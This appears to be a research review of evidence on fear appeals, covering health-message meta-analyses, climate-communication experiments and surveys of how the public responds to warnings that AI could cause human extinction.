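| You can do it | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 0.31 |
| It will be difficult for you | 0.09 |

Only telling people that the remedy works (response efficacy) made a reliable difference. Reassuring them about their own abilities (self-efficacy) added nothing, but only one paper in the collection varied the two separately, so this is weak evidence that reassurance is useless.

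The messages in the third row cast doubt on the recommended action, for example by telling readers that they could still catch HIV while using a condom, yet they moved intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. This is some evidence against the idea that a warning without a remedy backfires. But it comes from only 17 comparisons, and a condom that sometimes fails is still a remedy, whereas an AI warning that says nothing can be done offers none.

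Bigsby and Albarracín also separately analyzed experiments in which everyone saw a frightening message and only the efficacy information differed. There were only 19 such comparisons, with 2,166 people, but the average effect was 0.79, more than twice the effect of fear in the larger collection. Some of the weaker messages cast doubt on the remedy, which widened the gap, so adding efficacy information to an ordinary warning would probably have a smaller effect.

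If advice matters that much, campaigners may not need fear. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2008 experiment in which men who felt they knew a lot about the subject found a message containing only efficacy information more persuasive than a weak or strong fear appeal. Women who felt equally knowledgeable responded similarly to both kinds of message.

Teye-Kwadjo argues that health campaigns should drop fear altogether because they almost never instil all the beliefs about threat and efficacy that a fear appeal needs. He recommends "gain-framed" messages, which describe the benefits of acting, over "loss-framed" messages, which describe the costs of not acting. He cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 people in which gain-framed messages were better at encouraging people to prevent disease. But a loss-framed message need not be frightening. For example, "Without a flu shot you may miss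 a week of work" would frighten few people. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about fear.

### One-off actions, personal risk and the amount of fear

Fear messages worked about twice as well when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended a lasting habit, such as regular exercise (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). This supports the guess that Leventhal's tetanus message succeeded partly because a single shot ended the danger. However, the recommended actions were not randomly assigned, and Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that some other difference between them could be the real cause.

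They also compared messages that emphasised how bad a danger is (severity) with messages that emphasised how likely it is to strike the reader (susceptibility). The average effect was 0.43 for messages that stressed only susceptibility, 0.39 for those that stressed both, and 0.23 for those that stressed only severity. Messages that stressed only severity reliably changed attitudes and intentions but not behaviour (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63).

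Beyond a moderate level, making a message more frightening seems to bring no further benefit. In 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, high-fear messages did no better than moderate ones (d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24), though the interval is wide enough to allow for a modest gain or loss. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite newer studies that track the same person's fear instead of comparing groups. In those studies, the relationship between fear and persuasion is curved, so a group average may hide the point at which more fear stops persuading an individual.

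Tannenbaum's team also examined reminders of death, which appeared in 89 of the 248 samples. They found no support for terror management theory's predictions that such reminders work better after a delay and when the recommended action boosts people's self-esteem. Mentioning death made no clear difference overall, although on the day people read the messages, those that mentioned death had about half the effect of those that did not (0.16 versus 0.34).

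### Publication bias and hidden failures

Journals prefer striking results, so published studies may overstate how well a message works. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if journals reject nonsignificant results, the small studies they publish will tend to show larger effects than the big ones. Tannenbaum's team found no such pattern (a correlation of −0.02), and neither did Bigsby and Albarracín. Bigsby and Albarracín also ran a test that estimates how likely studies with different p-values are to be published. It gave some sign of bias at one setting, but correcting for it only changed the result from 0.25 to 0.24.

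These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Only 9 per cent of the articles in Tannenbaum's collection were unpublished, and checks for publication bias can miss it when studies differ greatly. Studies of death reminders also showed an impressive average effect, but other laboratories later failed to reproduce it.

Some fear messages can also backfire even when the average effect is positive. Tannenbaum's team reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that no category they examined had an average reliably below zero. They also estimated that about 85 per cent of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. With an average of 110 people per sample, this implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.45. If those effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.29, about a quarter of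 the experiments had a true effect below zero. That estimate is crude and depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. Bigsby and Albarracín estimated the same share of variation at 23 per cent in their own collection, which would imply almost no true backfires.

Some individual studies have found that fear messages do harm. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to make parents more willing to vaccinate, increased the false belief that vaccines cause autism. In *The Joint Effects of Social Norm Appeals and Fear Appeals*, people rated COVID-19 vaccination posters that used fear as less believable (5.03 on average) than posters that did not (5.97).

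### Vaccination messages since the pandemic

The pandemic prompted many new experiments. Of the 54 studies that Limbu and Huhmann reviewed in 2024, 42 appeared between 2020 and 2024, and 35 concerned COVID-19 vaccines. They counted studies instead of averaging effects. They also accepted only peer-reviewed articles in English from journals in the top three of four quality tiers, which leaves more room for publication bias than Tannenbaum's search did.

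Limbu and Huhmann found that fear messages improved attitudes more often than intentions, and noted that researchers have done too little to measure whether people actually get vaccinated. Four studies reported that fear had a negligible or negative effect on intentions. In one, Chinese adults who saw COVID-19 posters with fear appeals were less willing to get vaccinated than those who saw posters without them.

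The results also varied by country. Fear messages raised intentions in 87.5 per cent of the Chinese studies but only 33.3 per cent of the American ones, and in 81.8 per cent of studies from non-Western countries but 35 per cent of those from Western countries. The groups were small, and counting significant results does not explain why they differ. Even so, the findings suggest that a message that works in one country may not work in another, which matters for anyone seeking public support for an international treaty on AI.

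The evidence doesn't always fit Witte's model, under which a threatening message should fail with people who doubt the remedy. In one study, a loss-framed message worked better than a gain-framed one among people who doubted that the vaccine was effective.

### From a vaccination to a law

The most promising lesson for AI campaigners is to explain why a remedy works, which improved health messages in both of the large meta-analyses. This is harder to do for AI policy because no country has yet prevented an AI catastrophe by passing a law. A health campaigner can point to decades of data on tetanus vaccines, but someone arguing for mandatory testing has to rely on reasoning and on comparisons with aviation or medicine. Few readers of an extinction warning could also think of a remedy themselves, as many readers of a smoking leaflet do.

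Signing a petition or voting is a one-off action, more like getting vaccinated than flossing. On this evidence, campaigners will probably do better by asking for one specific act than by asking people to stay engaged for years. But unlike a vaccination, a signature achieves nothing unless many other people act too, and none of the meta-analyses compared remedies that work individually with remedies that need many people to take part.

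Health warnings that stressed only severity did not reliably change behaviour, so a warning that dwells only on how terrible AI extinction would be may not either. A warning that explains how a catastrophe could come about, and why it could happen in the reader's lifetime, might do more. Researchers would have to test this on AI, because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can't be measured the way doctors can usually measure the likelihood of a disease.

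Participants in health experiments also differ from voters. Their average age was about 23, and two-thirds were women, for whom fear messages work slightly better. The average effect was 0.34 among university students and 0.14 in samples from the general population. The margins of error overlap, so Tannenbaum's team did not treat this as a real difference, but we can't safely assume that voters would respond as strongly as students.

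Health warnings also tend to come from sources with little to gain. Tannenbaum's team could not test whether the source mattered, because most researchers hadn't described it in enough detail and many messages were presented as public service announcements. They suspected that fear appeals from self-interested groups, such as companies, would work less well than those from a respected public institution or a friend. If so, the average effect in health may overstate how well a warning about AI works when it comes from the head of an AI company.

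The experiments in this literature that best match AI are the few on shared problems. Tannenbaum's team found an average effect of 0.24 in 13 samples on the environment and society. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 0.06 in 11 comparisons on the environment, against 0.55 for cancer. The two sets of experiments differ, but only Tannenbaum's team counted attitudes, so frightening messages about shared problems may change what people think much more than what they do. Both sets are too small to settle this, and researchers have since run many more experiments on climate change.

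## Do alarming climate messages build support or despair?

Climate change is a closer match for an AI catastrophe than tooth decay or tetanus. It threatens everyone at once, most of the harm lies in the future, and nobody can prevent it alone, so campaigners mostly want people to support laws and treaties. Wu, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of the Knowledge Mapping of Climate Change Communication Research*, add that people cannot easily see climate change and get little sense of achievement from acting on it. They consider it harder to communicate than a health problem for these reasons, most of which apply to AI too.

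Climate campaigners do have some advantages, though. Temperature records show 150 years of warming, nearly all climate scientists agree on the cause, and wind turbines and solar panels already exist. AI campaigners have no comparable record, consensus or proven remedy.

### Two early studies against alarm

*"Fear Won't Do It"*, a 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, is an influential argument against climate alarm. Its two studies examined how members of the public responded to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention but tended to leave them feeling distant or powerless, while images linked to everyday life engaged them more. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to frightening or mild images and compare what they did, so the studies are better evidence of how people react to pictures than of whether fear changes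 behaviour.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) suggests why alarming climate messages can lead to disbelief. Many people believe the world is basically fair and stable. A warning that innocent people will suffer threatens this belief, and some people protect it by deciding the warning is false.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a study's first experiment, in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates rated how strongly they believed in a just world. The students then read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the terrible ending increased scepticism about climate change and the hopeful ending reduced it.

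Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that the second experiment had 45 online participants in 15 American cities. They unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it is not, then watched alarming videos about global warming. Those given the "just world" sentences became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

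With about 22 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size, d, is about 0.85 or more. That is almost three times the average effect of fear in health campaigns. Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues later planned to repeat the work with larger samples. Their plan, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), describes the 2011 studies as underpowered, meaning too small to give a reliable answer, and proposes new experiments with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many as in the originals.

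Other well-known climate messages have also looked weaker in larger tests. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues repeated experiments on three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that any of them was persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. The messages typically moved attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations.

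### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the broadest test of climate alarm, compared eleven interventions in a single experiment. The team invited researchers to propose interventions, received 36 proposals, and merged or dropped those that overlapped or would not work internationally. Between July 2022 and July 2023, 83,927 people completed the study. The analysis covers the 59,440 who passed two attention checks and a practice task, in samples ranging from 104 people in Tanzania to nearly 8,000 in the United States. Most participants came from online survey platforms.

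Each person was randomly assigned to one of the eleven interventions or to a control group that read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Each group had about 5,000 people.

| Intervention | What participants read or did |
|---|---|
| Negative emotions | Read a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change |
| Less psychological distance | Read about recent disasters in their own region, then described how climate change would affect them and their community |
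| Letter to a future generation | Wrote to a child who would read the letter as an adult in 2055, describing what they had done for the planet |
| Future self | Wrote a letter to themselves from the year 2030 |
| Effective collective action | Read about past successes, such as the restoration of the ozone layer |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause |
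| Working together | Saw a flier inviting them to join their compatriots in cutting emissions |
| Changing norms | Read that more and more people are taking action |
| Correcting a misperception | Guessed how many of their compatriots call climate change an emergency, then saw the real figure |
| Moral foundations | Read that clean energy keeps the nation's air, water and land pure |
| Defending the national way of life | Read that climate change threatens how people in their country live |

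The negative-emotion text told readers who worried about polar bears and melting glaciers that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", and that people who are young now could live to see them. The lines that Vlasceanu and colleagues quote offer no remedy, so in Witte's terms they raised the threat but not efficacy.

The researchers then measured four outcomes. The averages in the table cover all countries.

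| Outcome | How they measured it | Average | Effect of the negative-emotion message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rated the accuracy of four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", from 0 to 100 | 85.7 | No clear effect |
| Policy support | Rated nine measures, including carbon taxes, from 0 to 100 | 72.2 | No clear effect on average, but a fall among people with weak or moderate belief |
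| Sharing | Said whether they would post a climate fact on social media | 56.9% willing | Up 12.1 per cent, the largest rise from any intervention |
| Tree planting | Completed up to eight pages of a tedious number search, each of which paid for a real tree | 5.2 pages | Fewer pages |

The other interventions did little better on most outcomes. Reducing psychological distance raised belief by 2.3 points, the most of any intervention, and writing to a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 points. No intervention increased tree planting. The gains were small partly because people already believed in climate change and supported action, which left little room for improvement.

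The negative-emotion message had no clear average effect on policy support, but it reduced support among people whose initial belief was between 0 and about 65 out of 100. The average participant's belief was well above that range. A separate analysis of the same project, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, found that the message reduced support by 1.74 points more among conservatives than among liberals on the 100-point scale. Because there were eleven interventions to compare, one result with p = 0.033 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence about people with weak belief is more persuasive.

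The intervention that most increased belief in climate change was also alarming. To reduce psychological distance, the researchers told Americans about a record heatwave and about hurricanes Harvey and Irma, which killed 232 people. These were recent disasters in familiar places, whereas the negative-emotion text described future disasters around the world. Participants in the first group also took a quiz and wrote about their own communities, so it is unclear from the experiment which part made the difference. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that frightening facts always fail to increase belief.

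### Why did the same message raise sharing and reduce tree planting?

The two tasks differ most obviously in effort. Agreeing to share a post takes one click, while each page of the tree-planting task required participants to search 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. A frightening message may motivate people enough for the first task but not the second.

The post itself wasn't frightening. It said that giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60 per cent. The people who had just read something frightening were therefore volunteering to share a remedy, which looks like danger control, although it took very little effort.

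Tiredness could explain much of the fall in tree planting. The interventions that reduced it also took the longest, and the tree-planting task came last in the survey. In an exploratory analysis, Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took. Five of the shorter interventions then appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained.

A frightening message could also make small actions seem futile, since planting eight trees will not stop a disaster as large as the text suggests. Readers would then lose response efficacy, the belief that an action will work, but only for individual remedies. They might reasonably conclude that only a carbon tax or a treaty is big enough, in which case alarm could reduce personal effort without reducing support for laws. AI campaigners mostly want laws, so this kind of futility would harm their cause less than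 a general loss of hope.

Finally, people who have supported a policy or agreed to share a post may feel they have done their part. Vlasceanu and colleagues found no sign of this, since people who supported climate policy more strongly also planted more trees in every group. But people who care more about climate change tend to do more of both, which could hide the effect.

Some members of the team were less cautious in Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), where they wrote that critics are right to worry that doom and gloom can demoralise the public into inaction. In their experiment, one doom-laden text reduced effort on a tedious task at the end of a survey, but participants' fatigue could also explain that result.

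In a linked study, academics predicted the messages' effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. Campaigners should therefore test a frightening message before assuming it will spur people to act or put them off.

### When the alarm comes from scientists

The 2023 extinction statement was a judgment by experts, and climate researchers have tested messages of that kind many times. Rode (2021) reports that telling people about the scientific consensus reliably corrects their estimates of how much scientists agree, with a few exceptions. Some experiments find that it also changes people's own beliefs and their support for action, but others do not.

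*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Geiger, 2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. A message about the consensus had a substantial effect on people's estimates of how far scientists agree (d = 0.47), but only a slight effect on beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10) and on worry (0.05, with a margin of error that included zero). It did not directly increase support for public action.

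Some participants read a second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, but it worked no better than the first. A similar statement about AI could have more effect, because fewer people know what AI experts think than know what climate scientists think. But the climate results suggest that it would change what the public thinks experts believe much more than it would change support for policy.

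### Does alarm make people fatalistic?

Surveys can show whether frightened people support climate policy, but not whether fear is the reason. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 people in Britain about ten emotions. Those who felt more fear supported climate policy more, and those who felt more dread supported it less. Neither hope nor helplessness, the feeling closest to fatalism, predicted policy support. None of the ten emotions predicted whether people took action.

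These were general feelings at the time of the survey, not feelings about the climate. When researchers ask specifically about feelings toward climate change, the relationship looks stronger. According to *Emotional responses to climate change in Norway and Ireland*, people who felt more climate anger, anxiety or sorrow were much more likely to support policies to limit climate change. But caring about the climate could produce both the feelings and the support.

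Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, ran an experiment in which the two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. American parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had limited climate change and one in which it had done little. One group read a factual report, a second read letters that an AI had written in the voice of a person living in 2050, and a third read letters that seemed to come from their own grown-up child.

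Among parents, each extra point of fear about climate change on a five-point scale went with an extra quarter of a point of support for the policies on a seven-point scale. But the letters did not make parents more afraid or more supportive than the report did. The letter from a future child changed support by −0.05 points, with a margin of error from −0.25 to 0.14. Neither letter clearly increased donations from a 50-cent bonus. The letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by about 0.6 points.

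The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. This looks like a slight shift towards fatalism. Perhaps a vivid description of success reminded parents how far away it was. But Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and they included only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios. There were 659 in the report group and 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so more people seem to have dropped out of the letter groups. Those who stayed may have differed from those who read the report, which weakens the comparison.

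In *Tipping points ahead?*, Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022) tested for helplessness more directly. Critics had warned that talking about tipping points, thresholds beyond which the climate could change abruptly and perhaps irreversibly, would make people feel powerless. The 381 participants were mostly Germans in their twenties. One group read that warming would be steady if emissions continued, with a straight-line graph. Another read that it would pass tipping points, with a graph that curved sharply upwards. A third group read only basic facts, and a fourth read nothing.

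People in the tipping-point group saw abrupt changes as more likely than those who read about steady warming did (d = 0.54), so they had understood the message. But they did not think climate change was riskier, and they were no less confident in their own actions or in collective action. Average perceived risk in the four groups ranged only from 5.62 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. In a Bayesian test, Formanski and colleagues found that the data were about 80 times more likely if the message had no effect on perceived risk than if it had one.

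Participants could also pledge part of a possible €50 prize to an environmental group. Those who saw either graph pledged about €7 more than those who saw no message, so specific forecasts may have prompted some generosity. This exploratory result only just reached statistical significance. Nearly all participants already took climate change very seriously, so the experiment provides little evidence of how tipping-point messages affect people who doubt it.

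A small Italian experiment found that alarm increased motivation. In *Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act*, von Gal, Fabiani and Piccardi (2024) had 122 people read about archaeology, the causes of climate change, or its causes and consequences. Those who read about the consequences were the most afraid and also the most motivated to join others in action, sign a petition or vote for a party that fights climate change. Within that group, the people with the strongest intentions were the angriest, not the most afraid. But the group had only 33 people, and the experiment measured their intentions rather than their actions.

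### Is hope a better message?

Hope is often presented as the cure for fatalism, but researchers use the word for several things. A message can make people feel better, show them that a remedy works or tell them that others are joining in, and it can do one of these without the others.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages intended to increase public, political and financial support for climate action. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), the most consistently effective message told people that collective action has worked before and can work again, and that taking part can make them feel good and connected. It also persuaded Republicans to take financial action, such as donating money. The message combined evidence of success with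 the promise of a good feeling, so it is unclear which mattered.

Evidence of success may build support. In the 63-country experiment, reading about effective collective action increased support for climate policy, at least among people who already believed in climate change. By contrast, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that giving people feedback about their own carbon footprints, a popular way to show individuals what they can do, did not change their behaviour.

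Hope is harder to produce and may matter less. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (2026) reviews experiments that described environmental problems as threats to health. Four of them measured hope. In two, the health message made no difference, and in one it left agriculture students less hopeful. In the fourth, a message about solutions gave students more hope than fear, especially after a message about the threat. Under Witte's model, messages should also present the threat before the solution.

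A message can also sadden people without making them much less hopeful, so campaigners can't assume that an upset audience has given up. In a British experiment described in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, people who read scientific information about climate change were far sadder than a control group (d = 1.16), but only slightly less hopeful than people who read a fictional text (d = 0.22).

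### Paralysis or motivation?

The experiments provide little evidence that alarm paralyses people. If it did, frightening messages should reduce their belief that anything can be done, and their support for policy should fall with it. Messages about tipping points did not reduce that belief, and the doom-laden text did not reduce average policy support across 63 countries. The letters from the future made success seem less likely but left support unchanged. The best evidence for paralysis is the fall in tree planting, which has other explanations, and the fall in policy support among people who were not convinced that climate change is real. The second result looks more like rejection of the message than despair, since people who doubt a danger have no reason to feel helpless about it.

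Evidence that alarm motivates people comes from surveys, where fear and support go together, and from experiments that measure low-effort actions or intentions. But the doom-laden text had an average effect close to zero on policy support. Wu and colleagues describe research by Doherty and Webler (2016) that suggests why worry might not be enough. People who are highly concerned about climate change seldom try to influence policy, and communicators who want to change that should show them that others are acting and that their own actions have an effect.

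The 12 per cent rise in sharing may be especially useful to AI campaigners. Most people already say they favour regulating AI but rank it below other issues, so a message that gets people talking could help even if it changes nobody's opinion. But a widely shared warning could also reach people who find the danger implausible, and support for climate policy fell among people who felt that way about climate change. Belief in climate change averaged 86 out of 100 in the 63-country study. If far fewer people are that sure about an AI catastrophe, an extinction warning could lower support among a larger part of its audience.

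## What do people think and support after reading that AI could end humanity?

People are much less sure about an AI catastrophe than about climate change. In the American poll behind AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, participants estimated on average a 24 per cent chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity. The median was only 11 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. People who clicked a button to choose a range, the lowest being under 1 per cent, gave much lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider.

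Warnings about AI therefore have more room to change minds than warnings about the climate. Researchers have tested the AI warnings since early 2023, and they know far more about how these affect beliefs than how they affect support for laws.

### How far do warnings raise the perceived danger?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, ran one of the earliest tests. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, surveyed ten groups of 50 people. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing an article or video from real media, such as a Vox explainer or a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Beforehand, more than nine in ten participants left AI off their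 lists of the three most likely causes of extinction. Afterwards, about 40 per cent moved AI up their list or added it.

These surveys had no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to hear or thinking about the question a second time.

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran a poll for AI Impacts, a research group. They showed each of 500 people one of eleven short texts, all introduced as arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and asked them to estimate the probability before and after reading. One text, included as a check, argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Across all the texts, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it.

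The dummy argument raised estimates less than most of the real arguments but more than two of them, and participants rated it the third most compelling of all. Much of the change in a before-and-after survey can evidently happen without a good argument. Some of it happens because people who have forgotten where they left a slider rarely put it back in exactly the same place.

Counterarguments made a bigger difference than any argument did. In a small first round, Grace and Young listed objections under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised it. After the objections were removed, estimates rose overall. Experiments that present only the warning therefore probably overstate its effect.

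The least effective argument was that experts take the risk seriously, which is the argument of the 2023 extinction statement. A commenter on the post suggested that participants may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure, because the text gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believe and many participants had already named a higher figure. The 2023 statement contains no number, so it would not have this effect.

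At a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35. Soares and Kestin also wrote the survey report, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered the questions both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody restrains the AI companies rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

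Objections did not reverse the effect at Harvard as they had in the poll, perhaps because Soares could answer them. The audience was also unusually worried before Soares spoke. The median attendee put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 per cent, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey had said 5 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement had little room to grow and rose from 93 to 96 per cent, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

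Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the biggest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and another 4,800 Americans on 13 June. A randomly chosen comparison group read nothing. Everyone else read five headlines with opening lines, all on one randomly assigned topic: existential risk, immediate harms, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

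Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is typical of such questions, the headlines raised ratings by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. On a ten-point version of the question in June, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

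The "capability" rating is also hard to interpret, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone could think that AI is capable of killing everyone but never will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact.

In every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as disinformation and job losses, than catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two about the same. American voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had rated existential risks as far more damaging, so some people who read "existential risk" may not picture the death of humanity.

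### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

In 2023 many critics argued that talk of a speculative apocalypse draws attention away from the harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American.

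Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether the claim is true of individual readers. If it is, people who saw the existential headlines should have rated present harms lower than people who saw no headlines. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed those ratings.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
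| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the changes are the opposite of what the critics predicted, though only the February result is significant after the correction. Reading about one danger from AI may make the others seem a little more credible.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June study. Hoes and Gilardi report a P value of 0.45 for June, which implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the true change was probably between −0.18 and +0.40. If the two studies are weighted equally, the average fall is about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Large distraction effects are therefore unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

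*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim that discussing long-term AI risks distracts from present problems "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

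Her caution is right, because the critics were talking about more than private worry. A reader can be very worried about both bias and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose between them. Rating scales detect this competition poorly because every concern can rise together. A ranking would be better, since one risk can only move up if another moves down. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the risks in their first two studies, but the main text of their article does not give the results. Even a ranking would show only what voters think matters most. Testing the claim about institutions would require following hearings, budgets and news coverage over several years.

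### What happens to support for a law?

Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May 2024 they asked about AI governance and policies. Their main text gives no results for these questions either, which matters because their study, with 10,800 participants, is by far the largest randomised test of extinction warnings. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, used a real petition in a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), more than a quarter of them signed, but the trial was designed to compare extinction with other harms from AI.

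The most direct evidence on policy comes from a much smaller experiment. In 2023, a master's student at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or nothing. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either in the hands of bad actors or by escaping control. The fear version focused on the danger, the hope version described promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

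The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The share of people who rated the existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7 was 2 per cent in the comparison group and 9 per cent among readers of the fear article. Those readers also found their article less credible, which limited its effect.

Participants also said whether they would favour a federal agency that regulated AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for the agency, with no significant differences between them. Average support was highest after the hope article, although that article had raised perceived risk the least. People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support the agency, and so were people who felt afraid.

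This looks like the pattern fear-appeal theory predicts, since only the fear article offered no way to reduce the threat. But the student did not randomly assign people's belief that regulation works, and people who already like regulation probably say it is effective.

The fear article raised support the most for a six-month pause in the development of some AI systems. Fearful readers were more likely to support a pause, and hopeful readers were less likely to. That makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to want a pause. Campaigners who want a regulator might therefore choose a different article from those who want a pause.

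The student urges caution about the results, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right analysis. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the texts could explain the results. Republicans in the sample saw more risk in AI than Democrats did but were less supportive of regulating it, a pattern that deserves a better test.

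A larger American experiment, from May 2024, suggests that a frightening article changes opinions about AI far more than opinions about regulation. Researchers at Georgia State University gave one group a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, another a similar article about its benefits, and a third only a definition of AI. The article about risks covered jobs, medicine, policing and schools rather than extinction, so its effects can be compared with those of extinction warnings, but the experiment did not test such warnings.

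People who read about the risks were less supportive of developing AI, by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and rated federal regulation as more important, by 0.21 points. The P value and group sizes imply an effect of about d = 0.12 on regulation, compared with perhaps 0.37 on development. The article about benefits made people more favourable to AI but did not clearly reduce support for regulation.

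Even these effects may be slightly overstated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the comparison group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the groups started out equal, more than a third of the people given an article were lost, and those who remained were probably more patient and more interested in the subject.

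Shorter warnings have less effect. In an experiment, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed one group an image and a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55 per cent supported the development of AI, compared with 58 per cent of people who saw no message.

Effects look much larger when researchers ask people to judge how much their own views have changed. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they had become more concerned and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But nobody had recorded their views beforehand, and people who agree with a text tend to say it influenced them, even if they already agreed with it.

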